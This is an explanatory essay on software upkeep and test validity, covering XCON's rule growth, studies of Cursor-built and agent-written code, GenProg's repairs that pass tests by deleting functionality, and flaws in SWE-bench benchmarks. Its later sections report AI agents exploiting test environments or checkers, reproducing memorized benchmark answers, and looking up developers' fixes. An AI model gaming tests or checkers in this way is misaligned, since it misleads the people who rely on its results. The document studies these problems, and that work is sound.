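In April 1979 McDermott demonstrated a version with about 250 rules to some 60 people at Digital. It had taken three person-months to build and could configure simple orders. He guessed it had half the knowledge it needed, but it turned out to have less. Digital expected the September version to configure at least 75% of orders correctly.

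Digital then tested R1 on its 50 most recent orders. Six specialists spent eight hours checking the first order, two hours on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned details that human configurers didn't normally work out. After each group of ten orders, the developers corrected the faults and ran the failed orders again. The company concluded that R1 was ready for regular use, which began in January 1980. The person who had previously configured the orders supervised it.

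Between May and December 1980, staff at the plants reported problems with about 40% of orders. The problems fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Only the first three were faults in R1, so R1 probably caused problems in roughly 24% of orders. After the test, people at Digital had expected it to get at least 90% of orders right before long.

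The test had given a good indication of the result. Twelve mistakes in 50 orders meant that up to 24% of the orders contained one. It was wrong to assume that few problems would remain after the developers had fixed those twelve, because 50 orders were a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and new orders exposed new gaps.

R1/XCon became more accurate over years of correction. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders and reached 95 to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

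### The people and changes XCON needed

The number of rules fell once, when McDermott's team rewrote the program, and otherwise kept growing.

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 |
| September 1979 | about 750 |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | about 500 |
| December 1980 | about 850 |
| 1982 | about 2,000 |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |
| September 1988 | 10,129 |

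The figures up to 1980 are McDermott's own, so the count of 772 in his first papers must describe the program before the rewrite. The figures for 1982 and 1983 come from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a history that draws on a later paper McDermott wrote with Judith Bachant of Digital.

Most of R1's growth in the second half of 1980 came from new demands. Of roughly 350 added rules, only about 100 supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 gave R1 new abilities, such as planning the layout of a computer room. McDermott was shocked when a plant manager complained that R1 made its output less useful by adding missing parts to incomplete orders, since adding them had been a principal reason for building R1. The plant assembled what it could from an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, so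 the developers changed R1 to configure those orders a second time without the added parts. The change took less than a person-month, which supports McDermott's view that rules make additions easy.

The larger expense was a permanent staff. R1 had taken less than one person-year to reach regular use, but Digital then planned a group of twelve to look after it, or one person-year of work every month. The group had a manager, three people to collect data on components, five to maintain and develop the program, and three to fit it into the company's procedures. They also extended R1 to other computers, so not all of their work was repair.

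In 1984, Stephen Polit of Digital wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that upkeep was perhaps the most important step in building an expert system and probably the most expensive. Digital's group had needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon University before it could maintain R1 alone. The company later gave new maintainers a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. So although specialists supplied knowledge, as supporters of expert systems had promised, trained staff still had to turn it into rules.

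*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that by 1987 about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, four times as many as the whole program had when Digital first tested it. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier and began writing a successor in it.

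R1's earlier rewrite suggests why long-lived rule systems become hard to maintain. In 1980 four people spent about four person-months reducing its 750 rules to 500, although the new version could do more. About 150 rules disappeared because the team removed repetition, found more general rules and simplified the method. Developers who add one exception at a time have no reason to look for such simplifications. McDermott expected R1 to need more than one rewrite.

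Digital estimated that it saved about $40 million a year in costs from configuration errors, according to the Auckland notes, which cite a 1989 article by Barker and O'Connor. Middlesex University gives $25 million. Even the lower figure would pay for 250 maintainers at an assumed $100,000 each, so Digital could have employed a much larger staff than the original twelve and still saved money. The high rate of change was partly due to Digital's growing range of products, which human configurers would also have had to learn about.

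XCON therefore probably saved Digital many times what its upkeep cost, although the estimates of savings came from Digital itself, which had good reason to be proud of the system. The savings came from avoiding mistakes in a large volume of orders, so they do not show that rules are a cheap way to write and maintain software. Digital also had no working conventional program to compare the rules with.

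### What happened to other expert systems

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert Systems*, followed up commercial systems built in the early and mid-1980s. He started from a 1987 catalogue, located an important subset of its systems through a telephone survey and collected detailed information on each. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving.

Gill found that many systems were short-lived and that the most significant causes appeared to be managerial. Users did not accept a system, its developers left, the company had trouble moving from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain why so many systems were short-lived.

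Software Memories' *AI memories*, a retrospective on the industry, puts more weight on the technology. It lists the difficulty of debugging and maintaining a collection of rules, and the mistaken assumption that the rules already existed in specialists' heads. The two explanations overlap, because if only the developer understands how hundreds of rules affect each other, a resignation can end the project even though the system still works well at the time. Naur would say that the program had lost its theory, though a manager would call this a staffing problem. Digital avoided it by training a whole group, which a company with a small system and one enthusiast could hardly afford.

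Gill's result is also hard to judge without a similar survey of conventional software, since companies abandon ordinary programs too. A survival rate of one third may be poor or fairly normal for new business systems of the time.

Researchers also tried to build expert assistants for programmers. In the Programmer's Apprentice project at MIT, Rich and Waters stored common program fragments that a programmer could call up by name and combine. Their prototype worked inside a text editor, and they demonstrated it on small programs in Lisp and Ada. The US Air Force's Knowledge-Based Software Assistant was meant to record the decisions behind a program, so that maintainers could change the specification and derive the code again instead of patching it. That project produced prototypes for parts of the process. Neither assistant became an everyday tool for ordinary programmers, so neither has a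 record of upkeep like XCON's.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

Coding agents have not been in use long enough to have a nine-year record. The most detailed early evidence on upkeep concerns Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The study identified adopters by their Cursor configuration files and dated adoption from the first such file. Most projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and the data run to August 2025.

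For each adopter, the researchers looked for three projects in the same programming language with a similar history of activity over the previous six months. They made a difference-in-differences comparison that also controlled for factors such as each project's size, age and number of contributors.

| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 3% more, which could be chance |
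| Lines added | 29% more |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | 30% more |
| Share of duplicated lines | 7% higher, which could be chance |
| Code complexity | 42% higher |

The averages hide how brief the gain in output was. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. This is the reverse of a J-curve, in which losses come before gains.

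The researchers also tested whether the quality problems caused the slowdown. A simple comparison could confuse cause and effect, because a busy month produces both more code and more warnings. They therefore used figures from earlier months to isolate changes in warnings and complexity that the current month's activity could not have caused. They found that increases in both reduced the amount of code that projects added later, and concluded that these increases were major factors in the slowdown.

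The pattern may have other causes. A developer might adopt Cursor to build one large feature and then return to a normal pace. Some may have tried it for a month and stopped, and a configuration file shows only that somebody set it up. The adopters were mostly small projects, and half had three contributors or fewer. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to common practice in 2024 and 2025, not the effect of AI as a whole.

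The quality measures are indirect too. A checking program issues warnings about code that may be risky or untidy, and some are false alarms. The complexity score estimates how hard code is for a person to understand. Neither measures how many failures users experienced or how many hours developers spent on repairs.

### Defects and later changes

Studies from 2026 come closer to measuring upkeep itself, and they disagree. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested how well agents made a second change when they started from either a person's or an agent's code for the same first task. Across four benchmarks and four leading models, the success rate was more often lower when agents started from agent code than when they started from human code, although the effect varied with the model and the type of task.

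Standard measures of maintainability did not explain the difference well. The clearest sign of trouble in the code was that the agent's version behaved slightly differently from the human one. For example, an agent might round only the total tax on an invoice when a wholesaler's program should round the tax on each line. The code may be tidy and the first task may look complete, but a later change that relies on the line amounts will produce invoices a penny out.

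This result makes the Cursor study's measures a less reliable guide to how much work upkeep takes. Tidy code can still be hard to build on, and code with many warnings may cause no difficulty if nobody has to change it. The experiment is also biased, because it excluded cases in which the agent's first change had already dealt with the second task. In real projects, that extra work would sometimes save time. The experiment also didn't test how well people build on agent code.

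Records from real projects are more favourable to agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that developers reversed 1.1% of the commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That rate was 32% lower than for human commits.

The census also looked at what came before more than 60 million bug fixes. For each fix by a person, the researchers checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. They then compared how often this happened with the agent's share of all commits in the project. If an agent made 30% of the commits but only 10% of those just before a fix, the ratio would be 0.33. The measured ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. Commits by all three coding agents came just before human bug fixes much less often than their share of all commits would suggest.

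This is good evidence that agents don't fill projects with obvious bugs, but weaker evidence about damage that builds up slowly. The last commit to a file is often not the one that caused the fault, and a fault may take months to appear. If developers ask an agent to correct its own mistakes, those corrections don't count as human fixes. Agents may also do more of the safe work, such as writing documentation. Developers reverse changes that are clearly wrong, but they usually keep changes that work and make later ones a little harder.

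The two sets of results can both be true, because code that works now can still be harder to extend later. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) checks whether each problem introduced by an AI-assisted commit is still in the latest version of the project, allowing for renamed files and moved lines, and records whether anyone has changed the file since. This method could help connect the two sets of results, because a problem fixed within a day makes far less work for developers than one that remains in a file they edit every week. In May 2026, *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) still described the long-term burden as a subject with little empirical research.

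### Whether agents can make upkeep cheaper

Supporters of agents reply that complexity matters less if an agent also does the maintenance. Digital's maintainers took about three months to become proficient in XCON's rule language, and the first rewrite took four person-months. An agent already knows most programming languages and can read thousands of lines in minutes. If it can simplify old code with little effort, a team could clean up a program every month instead of waiting until it becomes almost impossible to change.

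Whether this rescues the early saving depends on how upkeep compares with what it would have been. If a tool saves *S* work-months during construction, and monthly upkeep changes from *u*₀ to *u*₁, the total saving after *t* months is

*S* − (*u*₁ − *u*₀) × *t*.

Suppose the wholesaler's system would take ten work-months to write by hand and 0.2 work-months a month to maintain. An agent cuts the writing to six work-months, saving four. All the figures are invented, including the 40% extra upkeep in two of the cases.

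| Upkeep of the agent-built system | Work-months per month | Total saving after one year | Total saving after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for the hand-written system | 0.20 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 40% more work | 0.28 | 3.0 | −0.8 |
| 40% more work, but an agent makes it twice as fast | 0.14 | 4.7 | 7.6 |

In the second case the saving is gone after 50 months, so a one-year study would have shown a clear success. In the third case upkeep adds to the saving, even though the program is harder to maintain. An agent needs to make upkeep only 1.4 times faster to offset the extra work.

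Nobody has measured these quantities for a large group of real systems over several years. The Cursor study gives some reason for doubt, because complexity rose even though adopters had a tool that could reorganise code. Either the tool was not good enough at this work or developers seldom asked for it. In the follow-on experiment, agents made the second change, and agent code was no easier for them to work with. It might have been if its only drawback were that people dislike reading it.

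Both results apply to particular models, and those behind Cursor in early 2025 were much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Better models could write cleaner code and fix more of the problems in code that earlier models wrote. To test this, researchers could give similar old systems to teams with and without current agents, send all the teams the same change requests over several years, and record the hours they work and the faults that reach users. Some requests should resemble the plant manager's complaint about R1, where the program does what its builders intended but the users need something else.

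## Does passing the tests mean the program is correct?

Programmers mainly use test suites to catch their own mistakes. Someone who writes a credit check for the wholesaler is trying to handle every customer, so if the program gives the right answer for ten customers, it will probably do so for most others. That inference is weaker when a computer tries thousands of candidate programs and keeps whichever one passes, because the program is chosen only for its answers on the tested customers. Genetic programming works this way. One of its best-known results was the automatic repair of 55 faults in real software, but most of those repairs turned out to be wrong.

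### How a wrong program gets a perfect score

In Koza and Poli's tutorial example, the goal was a program that outputs *x*² + *x* + 1. Suppose the fitness measure uses only three cases, *x* = −1, 0 and 1, with correct outputs of 1, 1 and 3. A program's score is the sum of its errors, so zero is perfect. An invented starting population has four programs.

| Program | Output for *x* = −1 | Output for *x* = 0 | Output for *x* = 1 | Total error |
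|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| *x* + 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *x*² + 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *x*³ + 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

To select parents, the computer might repeatedly draw two programs at random and keep the one with the lower error. The program *x* would lose to any of the others. Mutation makes a random change to one program, for instance turning *x*² + 1 into *x*² + *x*, which raises its error to 3. In crossover, *x*² + 1 might replace the 1 in *x* + 1, giving *x* + *x*² + 1, which is correct. If *x*² + 1 instead replaces the 1 in *x*³ + 1, the result is *x*³ + *x*² + 1, which also has no error on the three cases. The search stops at whichever of these two results appears first, although for *x* = 2 the correct one gives 7 and the other gives 13.

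The two offspring differ by *x*³ − *x*, which is zero in all three cases. A fourth case, *x* = 2, would eliminate this wrong program but not all wrong programs, because some wrong program will match the right answers in any finite number of cases. Such programs become more complicated as cases are added, so a search is less likely to find one. Passing many cases is therefore often good enough in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that the program is correct.

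### Koza's human-competitive results

*Four problems for which a computer program evolved by genetic programming is competitive with human performance* (1996) presented the method as automatic programming in which "What You Want Is What You Get". The method produces a program with a good score, so users get what they want only to the extent that the score measures it.

For some problems it does. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, counted 76 successes. A result qualified as human-competitive if it met any one of eight criteria:

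- it matches or improves on a patented invention, or would itself qualify for a patent;
- it is at least as good as a result that a scientific journal accepted as new at the time;
- it is at least as good as an entry in an archive that an international panel of experts maintains;
- it deserves publication as a new scientific result, regardless of how it came about;
- it is at least as good as the latest human solution to a problem that people have worked on for a long time;
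- it is at least as good as something that counted as an achievement when people first discovered it;
- it solves a problem of indisputable difficulty;
- it wins or holds its own in a regulated contest with people or with programs they wrote.

The results include electrical circuits, quantum algorithms, telescope eyepieces, game players and an antenna for a NASA mission. In 29 instances the computer reproduced what an earlier patent covered, and in two more it produced new inventions that qualified for patents.

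Only one entry was about repairing ordinary software. Another produced assembly-language programs for testing microprocessors, and several others were algorithms for mathematical or scientific problems. None was a business system like the wholesaler's. A likely reason is that engineers can use a simulator to calculate how good a circuit or a lens is under many conditions, but nobody has a formula for how well an order system suits its users.

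The criteria also leave out how often the search failed and how much preparation people did, so they give a software manager little idea of what to expect.

### GenProg and its 55 repairs

The one entry on software repair was an early version of GenProg, a tool that uses genetic programming to correct faults in existing C programs. Repair looks like a promising use of genetic programming because the search starts from a program that already does nearly everything right. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) tested an improved version on a large scale in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*. GenProg needs the program and a test suite with at least one test that fails because of the fault.

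1. It records which statements each test runs. A statement that only failing tests reach gets a weight of 1, one that passing tests also reach gets 0.1, and one that no test reaches gets zero.
2. It creates 40 candidate patches. Each makes a random edit at a statement chosen according to the weights. The edit deletes the statement, replaces it with a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or inserts such a copy before it.
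3. It scores each candidate on the failing tests and a random tenth of the others, with the failing tests counting double.
4. It selects parents by their scores. Crossover joins two parents' lists of edits and then drops each edit with a probability of one half. Mutation adds new edits.
5. It repeats this for up to ten generations and stops when a candidate passes the whole test suite.

The researchers searched the histories of eight open-source programs for every point at which developers had made a failing test pass, rather than choosing faults to suit the tool. With a limit of 45 per program, this produced 105 defects in 5.1 million lines of code, with 10,193 tests. GenProg found patches for 55 of the defects. The rented computers cost $403 in total, or $7.32 for each success, and a successful repair took 96 minutes on average. For comparison, the backup company Tarsnap had paid outsiders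 an average of $17 for each non-cosmetic fix.

Le Goues and colleagues wrote that they had not examined all 318 distinct patches by hand, and that developers would have to inspect and validate the patches. An engineer from the Mozilla browser project told them the costs would be "incredibly cheap" if the results carried over to his project, but warned that a fix had to be the right one. The work won a prize for human-competitive results in 2012 (SIGEVO, *Bronze Award 2012 Humies Scalable Human Competitive Software Repair*).

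### What the patches actually did

A patch is called plausible if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) downloaded the published patches, reran the programs and compared their output with the correct output. They did the same for two related tools: RSRepair, which makes similar edits but searches at random, and AE, which searches in a fixed order.

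| Tool | Defects reported as repaired | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

The first drop, from 55 to 18 for GenProg, came from faults in the test setup. Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, a set of image-processing tools, 73 checked only that the tool had ended normally and ignored the image it produced. The script that ran the tests for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP. A patch could therefore break the script meant to test it, and GenProg counted some of the resulting crashes as passes.

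The second drop, from 18 to 2, came from gaps in the tests. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches for those 18 defects, 104 were equivalent to deleting a piece of the program or leaving it early. Such a patch passes the tests when one test exposes a fault in a feature that no other test uses. Suppose the wholesaler's credit check wrongly rejects one customer. If the tests include that customer but nobody who really is over the limit, deleting the credit check makes every test pass. Similarly, the patches for libtiff removed a faulty check against oversized numbers, which reopened a security hole that let an attacker run code on the user's computer. Patches for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

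Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those as well, it produced no patches.

They suggested two reasons. First, GenProg can only delete or copy whole statements, and few of the defects can be correctly repaired that way. SPR, a tool that can make more kinds of change, is capable of producing correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg for only 3 of those 20. Second, the fitness score gave little guidance because most defects had a single failing test. The unrepaired program already passes all the others, so a nearly correct patch scores no better than one that does nothing useful. In the earlier example, by contrast, *x* + 1 scored better than *x*, so it was more likely to be selected.

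The researchers built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to show how little the genetic search had contributed. It makes a condition always true or always false, makes a function return early, or deletes a statement. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many as each of the three more elaborate tools. The researchers did not recommend it for repairs, but they found that its patches often pointed to the exact lines that needed attention, as when a test passes once the credit check is removed.

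Two of the four researchers, Long and Rinard, had built SPR, so they had an interest in showing that its competitors were weak. But the four published a test for each wrong patch they analysed, so anyone can check their verdicts. In a separate experiment with similar results, Durieux, Martinez and colleagues ran GenProg, Kali and a third tool on 224 faults in Java programs. They examined 42 plausible patches by hand and found only 8 that were undoubtedly correct.

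GenProg's low success rate was measured on 105 defects, but by Qi and colleagues' count, 36 of these were deliberate changes to what the program did, not faults. The old version failed the new tests because it lacked the new behavior. To "repair" it, GenProg would have had to guess a new feature from one or two examples.

### The GenProg researchers' response

On the website for *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, the benchmark's creators thank Qi and colleagues for studying the weak tests in depth. They also say the stricter checks are based on that group's "intuitions and insights" about what the programs should do. In 2017 Le Goues and three co-authors published a clarification that included results with other testing equipment.

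Someone has to decide which patches count as correct. Qi and colleagues accepted that this can be difficult in general but considered it clear for these defects. The developers' own repairs support their judgments, since every patch that Qi and colleagues judged correct behaved like the developers' version, and every patch they judged wrong behaved differently.

Le Goues also helped to measure the problem in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015), which borrowed a method from machine learning, where researchers train a system on some examples and check it on the rest. The programs were 998 faulty attempts at six small exercises by students on an introductory course. Each exercise had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor and one generated mostly by a computer. GenProg was given only the instructor's tests and found a patch for 60% of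 the 778 programs that failed at least one of them. These patches passed all the instructor's tests by definition, but the median patch passed only 75% of the tests in the other suite.

Smith and colleagues give an example in which the two suites changed places. The exercise was to return the middle one of three numbers. One student's program went wrong only when the first number was the largest and the third was the middle one. GenProg had six computer-generated tests to work with:

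| Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 |

Only one of these tests has a first number larger than the second, and its correct answer is the third number. One of GenProg's patches returned the third number for nearly all inputs of this kind. The patched program passed all six tests, but it wrongly returned 8 for 6, 2 and 8. It failed two of the instructor's seven tests, while the student's original program had failed only one.

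Across the experiment, GenProg produced better patches when it had more of the instructor's tests and worse ones when it relied on computer-generated tests, as in this example. Patching was riskiest for programs that already passed most of their tests, because a patch could fix little and might break a lot of working code.

The students' own corrections had the same weakness. They often failed the tests that the students had not worked towards, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. The students could not see the instructor's tests, but they learned how many they had passed, could submit as often as they liked and got marks for each test. People who work towards a score can evidently overfit to it too. However, exercises of about twenty lines are much smaller than PHP, and beginners are a low standard of comparison. *Quality of Automated Program Repair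 on Real-World Defects*, by Motwani, Soto and colleagues, again including Le Goues, extended this kind of testing to GenProg and three other tools on real Java projects.

### Automatic repair in use

Some automatic repair tools were used on working software, with people checking the results. Facebook's SapFix proposed patches for crashes in the company's apps, many of which an automatic testing tool had found. It could undo the change that had caused the crash or apply a pattern from engineers' earlier repairs, and then it tested the result. An engineer had to approve each patch before it went into the product. Janus Manager, a scheduling system for a rehabilitation centre in Iceland, recorded inputs that caused errors during the day and searched for repairs at night, after the staff had logged out. Its developers chose which of the suggested repairs to use.

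Both systems dealt mainly with crashes, which a computer can detect without knowing what the program is for. Checking only that a program doesn't crash is a weak test, as GenProg's patches for libtiff showed, so the reviewer has to judge whether the program still does its job. The time saved is therefore the time needed to find and write the repair, minus the time spent reviewing good and bad suggestions.

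An imperfect patch can also be worth having if the alternative is worse. ClearView, another tool that Qi and colleagues discuss, is meant to keep a program running safely. It observes the program during normal use, learns which conditions usually hold, and restores them when an attack breaks them. In one evaluation, a hostile team chose ten security holes in the Firefox browser and tried to exploit them. ClearView's patches stopped nine of the ten attacks, and the patched browser correctly displayed 57 harmless pages that the team had selected. At least four of the nine patches were correct repairs, but all nine kept the browser running safely. This result is more convincing than a score on the tool's own tests because the team that chose the attacks and pages wanted ClearView to fail.

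### Why more searching can produce more false repairs

Running GenProg for longer would not necessarily have helped, because when the tests are incomplete, a longer search may increase the share of passing patches that are wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool works on 100 faults. For 20 of them it can reach a correct patch, and each candidate has a 1% chance of being correct. For the other 80 it can't reach one, but each candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the tests anyway. If the tool tries up to 100 independent candidates per fault, it would be expected to find correct patches for about 13 faults and wrong patches that pass for about 1. With up to 10,000 candidates per fault, those numbers rise to about 20 and 51.

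| Candidates tried for each fault | Correct repairs | False repairs | Share of apparent repairs that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.7 | 0.8 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 7.6 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 50.6 | 72% |

As the tool searches more candidates, the number of repairs that pass the tests rises from about 13 to 71, but this fivefold increase overstates how much the tool improves. Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates brings seven more correct repairs, so a longer search is worthwhile at first. Beyond 1,000 candidates, almost all the additional patches it finds are wrong.

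Whether a tool returns a correct patch or a false one depends on how much easier the correct one is to find, and the tool can improve its odds by trying sensible candidates first. Prophet, another of Long and Rinard's tools, learned from developers' past repairs what a successful patch tends to look like, and it produced correct patches for 14 of GenProg's 105 defects. Language models take this much further because they have learned from a vast amount of human code, so their first attempt at fixing a faulty credit check is more likely to correct the check than to remove it. But an agent that keeps editing until the tests pass is also searching for a patch that satisfies incomplete tests. This is one reason to ask whether maintainers would accept the patches that earn agents high scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults.

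### When tests or proofs are enough

For some problems, passing a small set of tests proves that a program is correct. One of Koza's 76 results was a sorting network for seven items, a fixed series of steps that each compare the items in two positions and swap them if they are in the wrong order. Mathematicians have proved that such a network sorts every list if it sorts every list of zeros and ones. Seven items allow 2⁷ = 128 lists of zeros and ones, so a network that sorts all 128 is correct.

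The student exercise is similar. Three numbers can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties. A program that only compares its three inputs and returns one of them handles any three numbers in the same order the same way, so 13 tests, one for each order, are enough. The instructor's seven tests covered the six orders without ties and the case of three equal numbers. Six more tests, one for each order with exactly two equal numbers, would have completed the check.

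Most software allows far too many combinations of conditions to test them all. A wholesaler's system, for example, may respond differently depending on the date, the customer's past orders and what another clerk is doing at the same time. A computer can generate thousands of extra tests and use the old program's answers to check that a patch has not broken anything that used to work. It cannot use those answers to check the cases the patch is supposed to fix, because the old program got those cases wrong.

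A mathematical proof can cover every input, but it needs a precise specification. Some repair tools work with contracts, which are conditions that programmers write into the code to state what each part requires and guarantees. Qi and colleagues note that such specifications can let a tool produce patches guaranteed to be correct. But few existing programs have them. In March 2014, Smith and colleagues found that only 43 of the 4,685 Python-related packages in Debian, a large collection of free software, depended on the most popular library for contracts.

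The guarantee also covers only what the specification includes. If the wholesaler's contract requires only that the system never accept an order that takes a customer over the credit limit, a program that rejects every order provably satisfies it. To exclude that program, someone has to state which orders the system must accept, and that means deciding whether a customer who is over the limit may still pay cash.

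## Do higher benchmark scores mean more accepted work?

Companies that release coding models usually publish scores on benchmarks built, much like GenProg's 105 defects, from changes that developers had already written and tested. Buyers tend to assume that a model with a higher score will get more of their work done. That is true only if patches that pass the tests are good enough for maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, and if the higher-scoring model also does better on the tasks people actually give it. Two studies from 2026 tested these assumptions. In one, maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the tests. In the other, researchers followed developers who suddenly lost access to a high-scoring model.

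### From a bug report to a score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built *SWE-bench* (2023) from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged requests that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code with and without the developers' change, and kept only requests for which at least one test failed without the change and passed with it. This left 2,294 tasks.

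The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. After the model writes a patch, the benchmark runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, plus others (a median of 51) that check existing features. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

One task comes from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation from comments in code. A user reported that Sphinx wrongly formatted sections headed "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on, and included the suspect code and an example. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for such tasks, edited the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on. The developers' version checked the setting first. SWE-Llama got no credit because its patch failed a test that produced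 documentation with the setting off. If the tests had covered only the case in the report, the patch would probably have passed.

The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had checked. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of these need a change of only one or two lines. It introduces a benchmark of 1,865 tasks from 41 projects that leaves out very small changes. The developers' solutions average 107 lines across four files. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public. The rest are private, including 276 from the code of start-up companies, and no model solved as many as 20% of those 276 in 2025.

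SWE-Bench Pro also gives the model a much fuller specification than most developers get. One task asks for a change to Open Library, an online book catalogue, so that it looks books up in Google Books when Amazon has no record. People who had seen the tests added a list of requirements, such as logging a warning and skipping the book if Google Books returns several matches. The task also gives any function names the tests expect. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to tests that reject valid solutions with different names or behaviour. But the added requirements also settle questions that somebody has to decide in ordinary work, such as what to do about several matches.

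### Faulty tests and leaked answers

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) says the company dropped the benchmark because many tests were unfair and models had seen some of the answers in training.

Three experts had reviewed each candidate task before OpenAI chose the original 500. OpenAI later re-examined 138 of these that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they still found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

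| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% | The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task |
| Tests check behaviour that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% | The original change fixed three problems, but the task describes one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in the whole benchmark were flawed. OpenAI's estimate is closer to this than it looks, because OpenAI examined only tasks that were difficult for its model. Its result amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

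OpenAI also tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google for signs that they had memorized the answers. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some tasks. Google's model did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task description did not clearly specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

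Later scores make this explanation more plausible. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026, according to R&D World (2026), so it failed 25 of the 500 tasks. It must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. Remembered answers probably account for part of the score, though some of those judgments may have been too harsh, and a good model can sometimes guess a project's naming habits.

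OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some faults lower scores and others raise them. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, where a patch that only looks correct can earn full credit.

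Agents can also find answers while they work. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, modifies the official SWE-Bench Pro setup so that agents cannot look up the developers' fix in the project's history. On another benchmark, *SWE-Marathon* (2026), agents tried to exploit the test environment or the checker in 13.8% of runs.

### Scores in 2026

Anthropic's models made large gains on SWE-Bench Pro during the year.

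| Model | Released in 2026 | Score on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 69.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 89.9% |

By October, only one of the three leading-model reports that Berndt and colleagues examined, the one for Opus 5.5, still included SWE-Bench Pro.

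With 731 tasks, a difference of less than about four points between two models at this level could be chance. The same method gives the 10.8-point difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of about 6 to 15 points.

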